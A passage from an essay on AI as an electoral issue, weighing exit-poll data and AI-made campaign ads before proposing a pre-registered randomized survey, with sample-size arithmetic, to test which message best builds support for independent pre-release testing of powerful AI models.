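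The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, reports that 56% of voters in exit polls called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. That is hard to reconcile with the early-summer survey in which 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. AI may have become more important to voters in those five months. But the exit polls also covered data centers, which many voters associate with their electricity bills, and asked about each factor separately, so a voter could call many things a major factor.

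News reports about failed "AI ads" can also mislead, because many concern ads that campaigns made with AI tools. Such an ad can use a computer-generated Trojan horse to attack a candidate without mentioning AI policy. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) puts spending on these ads at $187 million or more, over 90% of it for Republicans.

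Nobody appears to have randomized where any of the AI ads ran, so we can't tell from the midterm results what effect the messages had. A campaign could have measured this at little extra cost by withholding its ads from a random set of precincts, as Coppock, Green and Porter's design requires, and comparing the votes there with those in the other precincts.

### A design that would answer the main question

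The main question is which of the five messages most increases support for rules on the most powerful AI systems, and whether the increase persists over time and after people hear counterarguments. One experiment could answer much of this.

Each message would have the same length and the same unnamed source, and would end by asking for the same law, one requiring independent tests before a company releases its most powerful models. If the requests differed, a weak argument could score well because it was paired with a popular policy. The China-competition message would have to support the law, for example by saying that America can win the race only with systems that work and that spies can't steal. The more familiar version, that rules would let China win, would serve as the opposing argument.

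1. Before the survey, the researchers publish the wording, the sample size and the main outcome, which is the share of each group that supports the law. Two further outcomes are whether people name AI among their most important issues and whether they click through to write to their representative.
2. Participants pass an attention check. The researchers then randomly assign each person to one of the five messages or to a neutral text of the same length on another subject.
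3. Everyone, including the control group, answers the questions, reads the opposing argument and answers the question on the law again.
4. Four weeks later, the researchers ask everyone the same questions without showing any message.
5. The researchers publish every result and the data, whichever message wins.

The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

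Here *p* is the support expected in the control group and *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of passing it if the effect is real. With *p* at 60% and *d* at three points,

*n* = 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0009 ≈ 4,200

Six groups of that size need about 25,000 people. At $2.50 per person, the first survey would cost about $63,000, or 0.3% of what the two AI networks spent on Alex Bores's primary.

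Comparing five messages with one control group creates five chances of a false positive. A Bonferroni correction would raise the requirement to about 6,200 people per group, or 37,000 in all. Alternatively, the researchers could keep the smaller groups and test the winning message again. With 4,200 people per group, chance would inflate the winner's measured effect by only about 0.9 points on average, even if all five messages were equally effective.

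If 70% of participants returned for the follow-up, it could detect only effects of about 3.6 points or more, so it might miss a three-point effect that had not faded at all. Asking the same people before and after the opposing argument saves money, but some will stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the argument look weaker than it is. Comparing parties would require even more participants.

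The design would also often fail to distinguish between messages that are about equally effective. Suppose the average effect is three points and the standard deviation across messages is half that, as it was for the election ads. The best of five messages would then typically lead the worst by about 3.5 points, more than the 2.1-point margin of error for comparing two messages. But the best would typically lead the second best by only about one point, and detecting a gap that small would take nearly 38,000 people per group.
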